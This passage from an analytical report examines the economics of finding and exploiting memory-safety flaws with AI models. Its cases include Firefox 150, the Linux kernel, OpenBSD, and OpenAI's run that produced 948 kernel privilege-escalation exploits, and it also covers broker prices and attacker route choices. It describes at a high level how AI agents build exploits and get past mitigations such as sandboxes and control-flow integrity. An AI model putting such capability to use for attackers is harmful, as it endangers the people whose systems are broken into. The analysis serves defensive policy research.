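Ablon and Bogart also expected more overlap where people use the same techniques, and BUSBY's methods may have differed from those of researchers who publish their findings. AI could increase that overlap, which would help defenders. If a criminal and a maintainer both run the same model on the same C library, they will probably find many of the same flaws, even if the library has thousands more that neither finds. The Ladybird flaw is one example of overlap, since Claude found it a few days after another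 researcher had reported it.

One example isn't a rate, though, and an attacker can choose a different model or harness. Researchers could estimate the rate by having two teams search the same program separately. If one finds $D$ flaws, the other finds $A$, and $m$ of them are the same, the total number is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{D \cdot A}{m}$$

Suppose one team finds 100 flaws and the other finds 50. If 40 of the flaws are the same, the program has about 125 in total, but if only one is the same, it has about 5,000. The estimate will be too low if the teams use similar models, because they will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. It would be more reliable if the teams used models from different companies. A maintainer could also use the overlap between those models' findings to judge how well a search with one model protects against an attacker who has the other.

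### The 271 flaws in Firefox 150

Mozilla's work on Firefox is probably the best-documented attempt to clean up a large C++ program with AI models. Through 2025, Mozilla typically fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month. It fixed roughly 60 to 70 in both February and March 2026, and 423 in April.

Mythos Preview found 271 of April's bugs, and Mozilla fixed those in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla's own staff found the remaining 111, about a third with Mythos Preview (for other releases), a third with other models, and a third with older methods such as fuzzing. The older methods alone found about 37 bugs, more than Mozilla's usual monthly total from all sources in 2025. So part of the increase probably came from people looking harder, not only from a better model.

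Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It generally bases a high rating on symptoms, such as a use-after-free reported by AddressSanitizer, without building an exploit to check whether an attacker could use the flaw. Many of the flaws would get an attacker past only one of Firefox's layers of defence. Still, they were not trivial. The few reports that Mozilla has made public include a 20-year-old flaw, a 15-year-old one and another that fuzzers had missed for years.

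Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs, although it was pleased with the direction of the work. It had shipped more fixes in the two small updates after Firefox 150, and it was still searching particular files and functions that people or automated signals had picked out. A later drop in the monthly count could therefore mean that fewer flaws remained, or only that Mozilla had finished searching the code it had picked out.

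The 41 outside reports don't settle this either, because Mozilla gives only the total and doesn't say how many described flaws its own search had already found. If nearly all did, Mozilla would be well ahead of other searchers.

### Whether each stronger model opens a new layer

Two months before Firefox 150, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser. Mythos Preview then found about twelve times as many. This seems like bad news for anyone who hopes to remove every vulnerability, because the first search missed far more than it found.

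LWN's readers disagreed about how much the comparison proves. One treated the earlier 22 as a baseline, and another replied that a proper test would run both models on the same code under the same conditions. That objection is good, because in the meantime Mozilla had also built its own harness, run many copies of it at once, and searched more of the browser.

Carlini and colleagues came closer to a proper test by also giving two older models one attempt at each of the 7,000 entry points on which they ran Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each produced roughly 250 to 275 mild crashes and one more serious crash, while Mythos Preview produced 595 mild crashes and ten complete takeovers. Some of the difference might disappear if the older models had more attempts, but it is hard to believe that all of it would, particularly the difference in complete takeovers.

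The evidence for layers is weaker in small programs that people have already searched heavily, such as curl, where Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability. Perhaps a program of curl's size can run out of flaws that models can find, while a browser is still far from that point.

Mozilla also found that some of its earlier work had closed off a whole route of attack. Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering shared objects in the browser's privileged part, and Mozilla responded by freezing those objects by default instead of repairing each case. It later saw in the harness's logs that the models had tried this route many times and failed. The browser was still in C++, so this favours keeping the code. But it also counts against relying on finding flaws one at a time, and so supports Gaynor's argument for removing whole classes of flaw.

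### A rising count in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel shows no sign yet of running out of vulnerabilities to fix. TechSpot describes a graph by Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's lead maintainers, which counts the CVEs fixed in each release. The count was about 500 per release from version 6.9 to 6.19, about 1,000 from version 7.0, and more than 1,500 in version 7.2. TechSpot expects it could pass 2,000 in version 7.3. AI tools found most of the recent CVEs.

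The kernel has about 40 million lines of code, so 1,500 CVEs is about one for every 27,000 lines. Most of them are low-priority or affect obsolete drivers and features that few people use. The maintainers have removed some of this code, including a batch of old drivers and the whole subsystem for ISDN, an old kind of digital telephone line. Deleting unneeded code is an unusually easy way to clean up, because it removes undiscovered flaws along with known ones.

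Both sides of the dispute would predict a rising count at this stage. If flaws are sparse, the first thorough search should produce a surge and then a decline. If they are dense, the surge should continue for as long as people keep spending more on searching. Three or so releases are too few to tell which is happening. Releases also contain new code, so even a count that stayed level for years might hide a steady fall in old flaws.

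Kernel developers could separate the two as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD, by choosing one release as a starting point and counting only the flaws already in it. They would also need to set aside the low-priority reports, because a hospital can learn very little about its risk from a thousand harmless flaws in old drivers.

### Cleaning up code that keeps changing

Even a C program with no flaws will acquire new ones as people change it. Ozment and Schechter found that 53 of OpenBSD's 140 vulnerabilities were introduced after the study began. Shi and colleagues conclude that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones did.

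Suppose each release adds $g$ flaws, and each round of searching removes a share $s$ of all the flaws present. After enough releases, the number left after each search settles at

$$N^* = \frac{g(1 - s)}{s}$$

If each release adds 50 new flaws, the number remaining after each search eventually settles at 450 if searches catch 10% of the flaws present, 50 if they catch half, and about 6 if they catch 90%. The initial number of flaws doesn't affect these totals. An owner who wants to keep a C program therefore has to search it thoroughly at every release for as long as people are changing it.

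Mozilla plans to do this by scanning each change as programmers submit it, and thinks that models may do at least as well on changes as on whole files. One LWN reader suggested that, with such tools, people might stop seeing new C code as irresponsible and accept it if a model has reviewed it. Another disagreed, arguing that once attackers have the same models, they will exploit flaws sooner after release, which makes it more valuable to rule out whole classes of flaws beforehand.

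The second reader seems right about projects that release code before reviewing it thoroughly. For projects that review every change first, the answer depends on $s$. A safe language prevents nearly all memory-safety flaws outside its unsafe portions, regardless of who reviews the code. Nobody has yet measured what share of new flaws a model catches in C.

### The curve that would decide it

Researchers could test whether thorough searching can make a C program safe enough by taking one release of a large program and adding no new features. They would have a model search it several times, with the same budget each time, and fix every serious vulnerability it found before the next search. Then they would have a stronger model search the repaired program. The following counts of new serious vulnerabilities are invented.

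| Search | If flaws run out | If each model opens a new layer |
|---|---|---|
| First model, first pass | 100 | 100 |
| First model, second pass | 30 | 30 |
| First model, third pass | 10 | 10 |
| Stronger model, first pass | 15 | 130 |
| Stronger model, second pass | 4 | 45 |
| Still stronger model, first pass | 3 | 150 |

The first three rows are identical, so a maintainer who sees the count fall from 100 to 10 has learned only that one model has found most of the flaws it can find. The useful comparison is between the first-pass counts of successive models. If those counts fall towards zero over three or four generations, and a rival company's model also finds few flaws, the optimists will have a strong case for keeping that program in C. If the counts stay level or rise, each new model will give attackers another chance to find flaws before the maintainers do.

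So far, the results for Firefox and for Anthropic's 7,000 entry points look more like the right-hand column, and those for curl look more like the left. None of these results came from repeatedly searching a program whose features had stopped changing. Mozilla is well placed to run that test because it says swapping a new model into its system is now trivial. It would have to keep a copy of one old release, apply only security fixes to it, and publish the count each time it changed models.

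## What it now costs to find a flaw

The cost of searching for flaws affects both an attacker's break-even point and a defender's chance of finding every flaw in a program. Published prices for finding one flaw with a language model range from about $4 to about $1,280. Much of that range exists because companies calculate the figure differently. Some divide the cost of a whole campaign by the number of flaws it found, while others count only the cost of the run that succeeded. Most of the figures also exclude the cost of having people check the reports and build the software around the model.

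### Tokens and working hours

The cost model of Pesoli and colleagues splits a campaign into generating reports, validating them, assessing their impact, packaging repairs, and triage. For anyone who buys access to a model by the token, generating reports costs

$$C_G = q\,(T_{in} r_{in} + T_{out} r_{out}) + C_{tools}$$

where $q$ is the number of runs, $T_{in}$ and $T_{out}$ are the tokens the model reads and writes in each run, and $r_{in}$ and $r_{out}$ are the prices per token. $C_{tools}$ covers everything else, such as the machines on which the model builds and runs the program. Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written.

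Validating $N_c$ reports costs $N_c h_v w_v$, where $h_v$ is the number of hours an expert spends on each report and $w_v$ is the cost of an hour. With $\pi_s$ again the share of reports that describe genuine vulnerabilities, the formula for the cost of a validated finding becomes

$$C_{finding} = \frac{C_G}{N_c \pi_s} + \frac{h_v w_v}{\pi_s}$$

Cheaper tokens lower the cost of running the model, but not the cost of having experts check its reports. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and takes half an hour to check each report. Each real flaw then costs $100 in labour if half the reports are right, and $2,500 if 2% are.

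If the flaw must also be proven usable by an attacker, the calculation has to include the cost of impact assessment and divide the total by the smaller number of flaws that pass it. Repair packaging and triage add the same amount per genuine vulnerability however accurate the model is, because those hours are spent only on genuine vulnerabilities.

### The Firefox campaign worked through

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 of Firefox's C++ files in two weeks. Anthropic published the number of reports but not the cost, so Pesoli and colleagues assumed values for the missing inputs.

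| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Unique reports submitted | 112 | published |
| Accepted vulnerabilities | 22 | published |
| Of these, high severity | 14 | published |
| Model and harness cost | $5,000–$20,000 | assumed |
| Expert time per report | 0.5–2 hours | assumed |
| Cost of an expert's hour | $100–$250 | assumed |

On these assumptions, validation costs $5,600 to $56,000. Adding the model's cost and dividing by all 22 vulnerabilities gives $482 to $3,455 each. Dividing the same total by only the 14 high-severity ones gives $757 to $5,429 each.

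The range is wide because every dollar figure in it is a guess, as Pesoli and colleagues make clear. But labour is more than half of the total at both ends of the range, so validation could easily cost as much as the model did.

The other 90 reports also described real bugs, even if those bugs weren't vulnerabilities, so Carlini and colleagues count all 112 as true positives. Dividing the same total by 112 gives a cost of $95 to $679 per bug.

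The cost per flaw depends on who is paying. A maintainer can divide the total cost by all 112 reports, since even harmless bugs have some value as possible future vulnerabilities, but an attacker gets little from 90 of them and would divide by the remaining 22.

The lack of false alarms also affects the labour estimate. A crash oracle had already shown that the bugs were real, so what remained was to decide which mattered for security. That may take less than two hours, the top of the assumed range, although a difficult case could take much longer.

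### Heelan's search with o3

Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* describes a 2025 search for flaws in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The search used an earlier model, OpenAI's o3, with no harness and no way to run the program.

Heelan had already found a use-after-free there by hand and used it as a test. Given the roughly 3,300 lines of code needed to understand the flaw, o3 found it in 8 of 100 runs. It reported no bug in 66 runs, and the rest produced false alarms. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

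Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, and it found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. But the other reports included a similar use-after-free that Heelan hadn't known about. Heelan estimates the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50.

Heelan doesn't give a cost, but it must have been small. The larger version was about 100,000 tokens, so 100 runs would have used about 10 million input tokens. At Opus 4.6's list price, those would cost about $50, plus the charge for the model's output.

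Reading the reports would have cost far more than running the search. At the hours and wages assumed for Firefox, reading 50 reports for each real flaw would cost between $2,500 and $25,000. Even if an expert could dismiss each report in ten minutes, reading all 50 would take a full working day. In 2025, a model could already search kernel code for about the price of a meal, but only someone with an expert available to check the reports could use the results.

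### Mythos Preview on OpenBSD and FFmpeg

By April 2026 the model could test suspected flaws by running the program. Carlini and colleagues report that their roughly 1,000 runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced "several dozen" findings. Pesoli and colleagues conservatively take that to mean between 24 and 48, so the average cost per finding was at most $833 if there were 24 and $417 if there were 48. The cost per useful vulnerability would be higher if some findings were duplicates or irrelevant to security.

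The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many vulnerabilities it found in total, so readers can't calculate the cost per vulnerability.

The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this number makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

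To see how much difference this makes, suppose that each run costs $20 and has one chance in 1,000 of finding a particular flaw. On average the search will cost

$$\frac{\$20}{0.001} = \$20{,}000$$

and even then success isn't certain. A thousand runs have a 63% chance of finding the flaw at least once, and a buyer who wants a 95% chance needs about 3,000 runs, or $60,000. (The real runs weren't identical attempts, because the harness assigned each one a different file, starting with the most promising. The difficulty is the same, since nobody knew which file contained the flaw.)

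The $20,000 also paid for the other findings. A fair estimate of the price per flaw is a few hundred dollars for someone who could use any of them, but close to the whole $20,000 for an attacker who needed the most critical one. In general, the price of one usable flaw is the cost of the campaign divided by the number of flaws found that would suit the attacker, so attackers will find one most cheaply in programs that have many.

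Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports a cost of about $4, which has the same weakness as the $50 figure. Xint, which sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, tested seven generally available models on a critical flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The flaw wasn't in their training data. In an early attempt, the best model ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. In July a model found it for $43, and by September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

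Unlike Xint, an attacker doesn't know in advance that the target contains a flaw, and so also has to pay for searching code that turns out to contain nothing useful. The test is better evidence of the trend in price than of what an attacker would pay, because the price of the same task fell by about 90% in two months. But the test covers only one flaw, chosen by a company with a product to sell.

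### OpenAI's Linux kernel run

The largest campaign with a published price is OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, announced on 4 November 2026 in *A thousand fewer paths to root*. In one run, the company's system validated 948 vulnerabilities and wrote patches for them. All 948 allowed local privilege escalation, which lets someone with ordinary access to a machine take full control of it.

*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes how AI agents searched the Linux kernel in stages. Scout agents picked out the parts of the kernel most worth examining, and analyst agents read those parts and flagged suspicious code. Triage agents then confirmed 1,724 vulnerabilities by reproducing them in isolated virtual machines. Exploit agents tried to attack the kernel through these vulnerabilities despite its mitigations, and succeeded with 948, or 55%.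 The other 776 may be useless to an attacker, or may just have been too hard for this model to exploit.

According to De Wachter and colleagues, the run used $1,213,430 of API credits, which is what OpenAI would charge for that much use of the model. That is about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws, or about $704 for each of the 1,724. Even the lower figure overstates the cost of finding a flaw, because the total also covers the exploit attempts and the patches.

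The following table shows how much the divisor matters.

| Campaign | Model cost | Divided by | Price each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | under $50 | the one successful run | under $50 |
| OpenBSD | under $20,000 | 24–48 findings (assumed count) | at most $417–$833 |
| Linux kernel | $1,213,430 | 1,724 reproduced vulnerabilities | $704 |
| Linux kernel | $1,213,430 | 948 vulnerabilities with exploits | $1,280 |

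The kernel flaws cost more than the OpenBSD findings, but each of the 948 came with a working exploit. The OpenBSD findings varied in severity, and the worst could only crash a machine.

An attacker who wants full control of one Linux machine needs only one such flaw, which should cost roughly $1,280 to find, not $1.2 million, if OpenAI's average holds from the beginning of a search. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that OpenAI hasn't released the model, so an ordinary criminal could not yet buy that search. Prices fell quickly in Xint's test, so that protection may not last long.

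$1.2 million is a small sum for the kernel's defenders. It comes to about three cents for each of the kernel's 40 million lines, although the agents closely read only the parts that the scouts had chosen. One search is about thirty times cheaper than a rewrite, which IFP estimated at a dollar a line, but the owner has to repeat the search as the code changes and models improve. OpenAI reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities, which suggests that this run missed some.

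### What the API bill leaves out

One cost left out is the pay of the contractors who had checked 198 of Anthropic's reports by April. At the hours and wages assumed for Firefox, that work would have cost between $9,900 and $99,000, compared with about $30,000 in model costs for OpenBSD and FFmpeg together. The two sums don't cover the same work, because the 198 reports came from many projects, but the contractors could easily have cost as much as the model.

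The figures also leave out the salaries of the engineers who built the harness. Carlini and colleagues used a simple one, which gives the model a short instruction and a copy of the program, then asks another copy of the model whether each finding is real and interesting. OpenAI's system has several kinds of agent and must have taken much more work. If it cost $300,000 in salaries (an invented figure), that would add about $316 per flaw when spread over 948 flaws, but $10,000 per flaw for a company that used the same system to find 30 flaws in a smaller program. Such fixed costs favour large campaigns, unless somebody publishes a good harness for others to use.

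The bill for the final run may not include failed trial runs made while preparing the harness. The list price of tokens also only approximates the actual cost, because a company that runs its own model may pay much less than it charges customers.

For a maintainer, repair is the biggest cost that the API bill leaves out. Leong writes that OpenAI "found and fixed" the flaws, but the same article describes the patches as candidates for human review. That review is necessary, because Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that two leading models rarely produced a complete and harmless patch for six difficult vulnerabilities. At IFP's assumed $3,000 per fix, repairing all 948 flaws would cost about $2.8 million, more than twice the API bill.

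Attackers don't pay for repairs, and they can ignore any report that looks like hard work. They still need a harness and someone or something to check the results, so they also spend more than the API price, but the gap is smaller than it is for defenders.

### Small models on desktop hardware

If only the most expensive models could find flaws, the companies that own them could keep the price high or refuse to sell. De Wachter and colleagues tested what a team could find without access to such models. They searched more than 4,000 C and C++ projects on three desktop machines, which NVIDIA listed at $6,950 each by October 2026, and confirmed 187 memory-safety flaws. By their worst-case ratings, 12 are critical and 148 are high-severity.

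Most of the search used ordinary software rather than a language model. The researchers chose projects that many other programs and systems depend on, and in later rounds they concentrated on those outside OSS-Fuzz. The software scanned each project for incomplete fixes and for risky patterns, such as letting an outsider's data determine how much the program copies into a fixed-size space. It could process about a thousand projects an hour on two of the machines. The researchers then used a model with about 4 billion parameters to score the suspicious functions and decide which ones to examine first.

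The model is a poor detector, but ranking likely functions first can still save an expert a lot of reading. In one trial, 2 of 30 randomly sampled candidate functions were worth pursuing. After further filtering and ranking, 9 of the top 30 were. This reduced the number of functions an expert had to read for each lead from 15 to between three and four.

Part of that improvement came from the filtering, so the researchers also tested the ranking separately. For each of 75 publicly known vulnerabilities, they ran the search on the project as it was just before the fix. The ranking put the faulty function in the project's top 25 in only 16 cases, a modest gain over the roughly 11 expected by chance.

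Dividing the price of the three machines by 187 gives about $111 per flaw, but this isn't what each flaw cost to find, because the machines can be used again and the figure omits the most skilled work. Stronger coding agents and human reviewers checked the leads and wrote the programs that reproduced each crash, and De Wachter and colleagues didn't measure what that cost. The campaign therefore shows that a cheap model can help decide where to look, but not that it can find and confirm flaws by itself.

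Better evidence for that comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro, the downloadable model whose reports on one company's code were 94.5% correct. It is much larger than the models that run on a desktop, but its makers can't take it back from anyone who has a copy.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

Within days of the Mythos Preview announcement, Stanislav Fort of AISLE published a test of small and open-weight models. He gave them the specific functions that contained some of the flaws Anthropic had described, and they often recognised the flaws. Fort concluded that the advantage came more from the system around the model than from the model itself. AISLE sells such a system, but others have obtained similar results. De Wachter and colleagues cite one test in which an open model matched a leading one when both saw only the relevant function.

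Pesoli and colleagues object to treating this kind of result as discovery, because anyone who selects the right function has already solved much of the problem. A model might recognise a flaw as soon as it sees the right files together, but still need hundreds of failed runs before it looks at them.

Heelan measured part of this effect by testing o3 on the same flaw and changing only the amount of surrounding code. With three to four times as much code, o3's success rate fell from 8% to 1%. Even the larger selection was a small part of the kernel's 40 million lines, and Heelan had told the model to look for use-after-frees.

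Fort's supporters reasonably reply that a program can show a model every function in turn, so nobody has to know where the flaw is. This would work if the model didn't flag harmless functions, but a test that contains only vulnerable functions can't measure whether it does.

De Wachter and colleagues tried several other small models, and one of them, Granite Guardian 3.1-2B, flagged 99% of the vulnerable functions. In a test with nothing else in it, that would look superb. But it also flagged 84% of the harmless ones. If $b$ is the share of functions that are vulnerable, $t$ the share of those that a model flags, and $f$ the share of harmless functions that it flags, then the share of its warnings that are right is

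$$\pi_s = \frac{t\,b}{t\,b + f\,(1 - b)}$$

If one candidate in 200 is a real flaw, as De Wachter and colleagues assume in one of their tests, about one in 170 of Granite's warnings would be right, which is barely better than picking candidates at random. The model they actually used flagged 15% of vulnerable functions and 6% of harmless ones when they treated it as a detector. With the same share of real flaws, about one in 81 of its warnings would be right, but it would miss 85% of the flaws.

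In another test that De Wachter and colleagues cite, open models running on a single consumer graphics card found the flaw they were meant to find, but also raised many false alarms. The results became usable only after the researchers added a stage that checked whether an attacker's data could reach the suspicious code.

A crash oracle can do much of the sorting, so false alarms needn't take up an expert's time. But the system must still write an input that triggers the suspected flaw, which is much harder than saying whether a function contains one. Fort may well be right that a good system can compensate for a weaker model. Researchers could test this by giving a small model and a leading one the same harness, whole programs and budget, with no hints about where the flaws are. If the small model found nearly as many flaws, keeping the strongest models from the public would do little to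 raise an attacker's costs.

### What campaigns would have to publish

Nobody can yet rank these campaigns by cost, because each company reports different things. Pesoli and colleagues propose a minimum set of figures, which a company could publish as totals without revealing details of any flaw:

- the number of raw candidates, of distinct candidates, of reports submitted and of findings accepted
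- how severe the accepted findings are, how many an attacker could exploit, and what evidence supports this
- the number of runs, the cost of failed runs, and the time until the first useful finding
- the hours that people spent on validation, impact assessment and maintainers' review
- the work that went into the harness, and the cost of computing and tools
- how many findings have led to a finished patch and test

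Reporting the time until the first useful finding would help most in distinguishing finding a flaw from recognising one. If a system reached a flaw in an hour because someone pointed it at the right file, whoever reported the result would have to include that help in the engineering effort.

Companies could put less emphasis on the age of the bugs they find. Pesoli and colleagues argue that a 20-year-old mistake in code that no attacker can reach matters less than a two-week-old one that is exposed to the network. Someone may already have known about an old bug, since private researchers and governments have been studying the same programs for decades and don't publish everything they find.

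Companies are probably least likely to record the hours spent checking reports, and those hours can reverse a comparison. For example, one campaign might spend $10,000 on a model and submit 100 reports, while another spends $2,000 and submits 400. If each leads to 80 accepted vulnerabilities, the model costs $125 per vulnerability in the first campaign and $25 in the second. If checking each report takes an expert half an hour and costs $50, the totals rise to about $188 and $275 per vulnerability. The second campaign also uses 200 hours of experts' time, compared with 50 for the first. In an open-source project, volunteers may have to supply those hours unpaid.

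## What it costs to turn a flaw into an attack, and what attackers do

An attacker who has paid a few hundred dollars to find a flaw still has to build an exploit, and will use that exploit only if there is no easier way into the target. In 2026 models became far better at building exploits. It is harder to tell how much attacks have changed, partly because the available records miss the attackers who are best at hiding.

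### What a flaw needs before it is an attack

Suppose a picture library contains a use-after-free. If the program using the library opens only its own icons, an attacker's data never reaches the faulty line and the flaw is harmless. If the program opens pictures from strangers, an attacker can reach the flaw but may only be able to crash the program. To do more than that, they need some control over what the program writes to memory, or where.

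The exploit also has to be reliable, because a failed attempt often crashes the program and may alert its owner. Reliability falls quickly as an exploit chain gets longer. If each of $k$ exploits works with probability $r$, independently of the others, the whole chain works with probability $r^k$. Four exploits that each work 90% of the time make a chain that works 66% of the time. At 70% each, the chain works only 24% of the time.

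Then the exploit has to get past the target's mitigations, which block different steps of an attack.

| Mitigation | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Address randomisation | An attacker knowing in advance where a program keeps its code and data |
| Non-executable memory | The processor running an attacker's data as if it were instructions |
| Control-flow integrity | The program jumping to a place that its code never jumps to in normal use |
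| Shadow stack | A function returning to an address that an attacker has altered |
| Sandbox | Code under an attacker's control reaching files, devices or other programs |
| Memory tagging | A program using memory through an out-of-date or misplaced reference |

Memory tagging comes closest to catching the flaw itself. The processor puts a small label on each block of memory, and the program's reference to that block carries the same label. If the program reads or writes past the end of its list into a block with a different label, the processor stops it. With 16 possible labels, a stray access to a randomly labelled block would go undetected about one time in 16. Tagging can protect C code that nobody has rewritten, but it needs a processor that supports it, which most old routers and printers lack.

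Pesoli and colleagues use $\pi_e$ for the share of genuine vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit. If a validated finding costs $C_{finding}$, each exploitable flaw costs $C_{finding} / \pi_e$, not counting the work of identifying which flaws are exploitable. For example, if a validated finding costs $500 and one in 50 is exploitable, each exploitable flaw costs $25,000. In OpenAI's kernel run, $\pi_e$ was at least 55%, so dividing by it less than doubled the cost.

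### What brokers paid in 2024

Brokers buy exploits and resell them, and governments are among their main customers. In 2024 one broker, Crowdfense, offered $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone zero-day, according to press reports cited by Pesoli and colleagues. It offered up to $5 million for Android, $3.5 million for Safari and $3 million for Chrome. The highest prices are for exploit chains that work remotely without any action by the victim, escape the sandbox and leave little trace.

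Companies pay much less for reports of flaws in their own products. Google's reward programme paid out a record total of just over $17 million in 2025, enough to buy about three iPhone exploits at Crowdfense's prices. But someone who reports a flaw to Google usually doesn't have to supply an attack that works against a fully defended phone.

Broker prices for exploits had been rising as phone and browser makers improved their defences. These prices show how hard phones and browsers were to attack before the models of 2026, but they don't measure the cost of building an exploit. Pesoli and colleagues point out that price also depends on scarcity, legal risk and whether the buyer has a cheaper way to reach the same goal.

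AI could therefore raise or lower exploit prices. If it lets attackers build exploit chains cheaply, supply will grow and prices should fall. If it helps defenders fix hundreds of flaws a month, some of the exploits that brokers already hold will stop working, and prices should rise as the rest become scarcer. A steep fall would be bad news for phone owners unless buyers had found easier ways in, while a rise might mean that defenders were winning.

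### What models can exploit, and with which defences on

In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. The model had produced two working Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts. In April Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview, given the same task, produced working exploits 181 times. In 29 more cases it gained control of the processor's registers, a step short of a working exploit.

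This experiment tested attacks on Firefox's JavaScript engine without the sandbox that normally adds an outer layer of defence. The 181 successes were repeated attacks on one set of known flaws, which Firefox 148 had already fixed. Still, the cost per exploit must have fallen a lot. The Opus 4.6 experiment cost about $4,000, or $2,000 per exploit. Even if the Mythos Preview experiment had cost ten times as much in total, each success would have cost about $220.

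Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on far more programs, using about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Mythos Preview took complete control only ten times, in about 0.14% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 never did. The test also measured control over one program at a time, without accounting for any sandbox that might surround that program in real use.

In the QuickJS experiment, by contrast, Heelan switched defences on. For the hardest task, the program had address randomisation, non-executable memory, control-flow integrity, a shadow stack and a sandbox that stopped it from starting other programs. Heelan had also removed QuickJS's usual functions for accessing files. GPT-5.2 still wrote a file, in just over three hours. That run cost about $50, or about $150 including the runs made in parallel. Most of the easier tasks took under an hour. With Claude Opus 4.5,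 a run that used its full token allowance cost about $30, but the model failed in two of the six settings.

The agents relied on known gaps in these mitigations, as human exploit writers usually do. They found no new, general way to defeat any of the mitigations. The experiment suggests that getting past imperfect mitigations no longer requires an expensive expert, but it doesn't show that the mitigations are worthless.

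Heelan wanted AI companies to use billions of tokens attacking hard targets such as Linux and Firefox, and to publish the number of exploits even if it was zero. OpenAI's kernel run, which produced 948 exploits, came fairly close to doing this for Linux.

For fully defended browsers, the evidence is mostly individual successes, such as the exploit chain Mythos Preview used to escape two sandboxes. It also built an exploit that gave a stranger on the network full control of a FreeBSD server. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for similar exploits in the evening and had a working one by morning. But it failed to exploit a memory error it had found in a program for running virtual machines. The published cases are too few to give a success rate, which an attacker would need to know before paying for the search.

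### How often attackers exploit vulnerabilities

Attackers who get better at writing exploits may not break in more often, because they often get in by other means. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, which Pesoli and colleagues cite, found that attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of cases, by abusing login details in 22%, and by phishing (tricking people with fraudulent messages) in 16%. Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins, put exploitation at 33% in its 2025 report, ahead of stolen login details at 16% and email phishing at 14%. Its percentages cover only cases where it could identify the way in, and its clients may not be typical.

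Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, 48% of them in products for businesses. All these figures predate Mythos Preview and cover every kind of vulnerability, not only memory-safety flaws.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports newer figures from the security firm VulnCheck. By mid-November, more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been published that year, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

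The share of vulnerabilities that were exploited held steady while the total doubled, so the number exploited also roughly doubled. At 1.4%, it would have risen from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026, with six weeks of the year left. If the extra records had mostly described harmless flaws, the share should have fallen. These numbers are rough because attackers may not exploit some of the year's flaws until later, and having more researchers watching for attacks would also raise the count.

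The exploited share, 1.4%, is nearly three times the 0.5% that IFP assumed. Using 1.4% in IFP's calculation raises the average cost of a vulnerability from $27,000 to about $70,000, provided each exploited one still costs its victims $4.8 million. That would strengthen the case for replacing C code, but the 1.4% covers software in every language, and published flaws are probably not typical of undiscovered ones.

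### Passwords and old flaws

An attacker who wants a company's files will usually take the easiest way to get them. *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), an October advisory from the FBI, CISA, NSA and NCSC-UK, describes attackers who stole data from organisations around the world. The eight vulnerabilities it lists have CVE numbers from 2014 to 2023, so even attackers with government links were using flaws up to twelve years old. They also used password spraying, trying a few common passwords on many accounts.

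Such an attacker compares routes by their expected cost per success, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of working. The figures below are invented.

| Route | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password spraying | $500 | 10% | $5,000 |
| New exploit, at the old price | $200,000 | 80% | $250,000 |
| New exploit, 95% cheaper | $10,000 | 80% | $12,500 |
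| New exploit, 99% cheaper | $2,000 | 80% | $2,500 |

If the cost of exploits falls by 95%, the attacker here still uses passwords because they are cheaper, but after a 99% fall the attacker switches to exploits. Records of break-ins could therefore stay flat for years while exploits became much cheaper, then change quite suddenly. An exploit that works on many victims becomes cheaper than passwords sooner, because the attacker can spread its cost over all of them.

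The other routes are getting easier too. *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) describes attackers who combined AI with custom malware and the theft of login details. Schneier notes that AI-generated deepfakes already make it easier to trick people, and expects attackers to rely more on such tricks if software becomes harder to break. But requiring a second proof of identity at login makes a stolen password less useful, so some attackers may go back to exploits.

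### Attacks missing from the records

A break-in is counted only if somebody notices it and works out how it happened, so Google's count of 90 zero-days leaves out any that nobody caught. The number missing could be large, since the exploits in BUSBY's stockpile lasted 6.9 years on average before an outsider published the underlying flaw. Schneier expects some attackers who hold rare zero-days to use them slowly and sparingly to avoid detection, as the major intelligence agencies do now.

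Suppose 30 of 100 break-ins use exploits and the other 70 use passwords or phishing. If investigators detect and explain 20% of the first group and 70% of the second, their records will contain 6 exploit cases and 49 others. Exploits will appear to account for 11% of break-ins instead of the true 30%.

This doesn't mean that hidden attacks have increased. If investigators miss the same proportion of attacks every year, their totals are too low but still show the trend. The figures would be misleading about the trend if AI also helped attackers hide or helped defenders notice more attacks.

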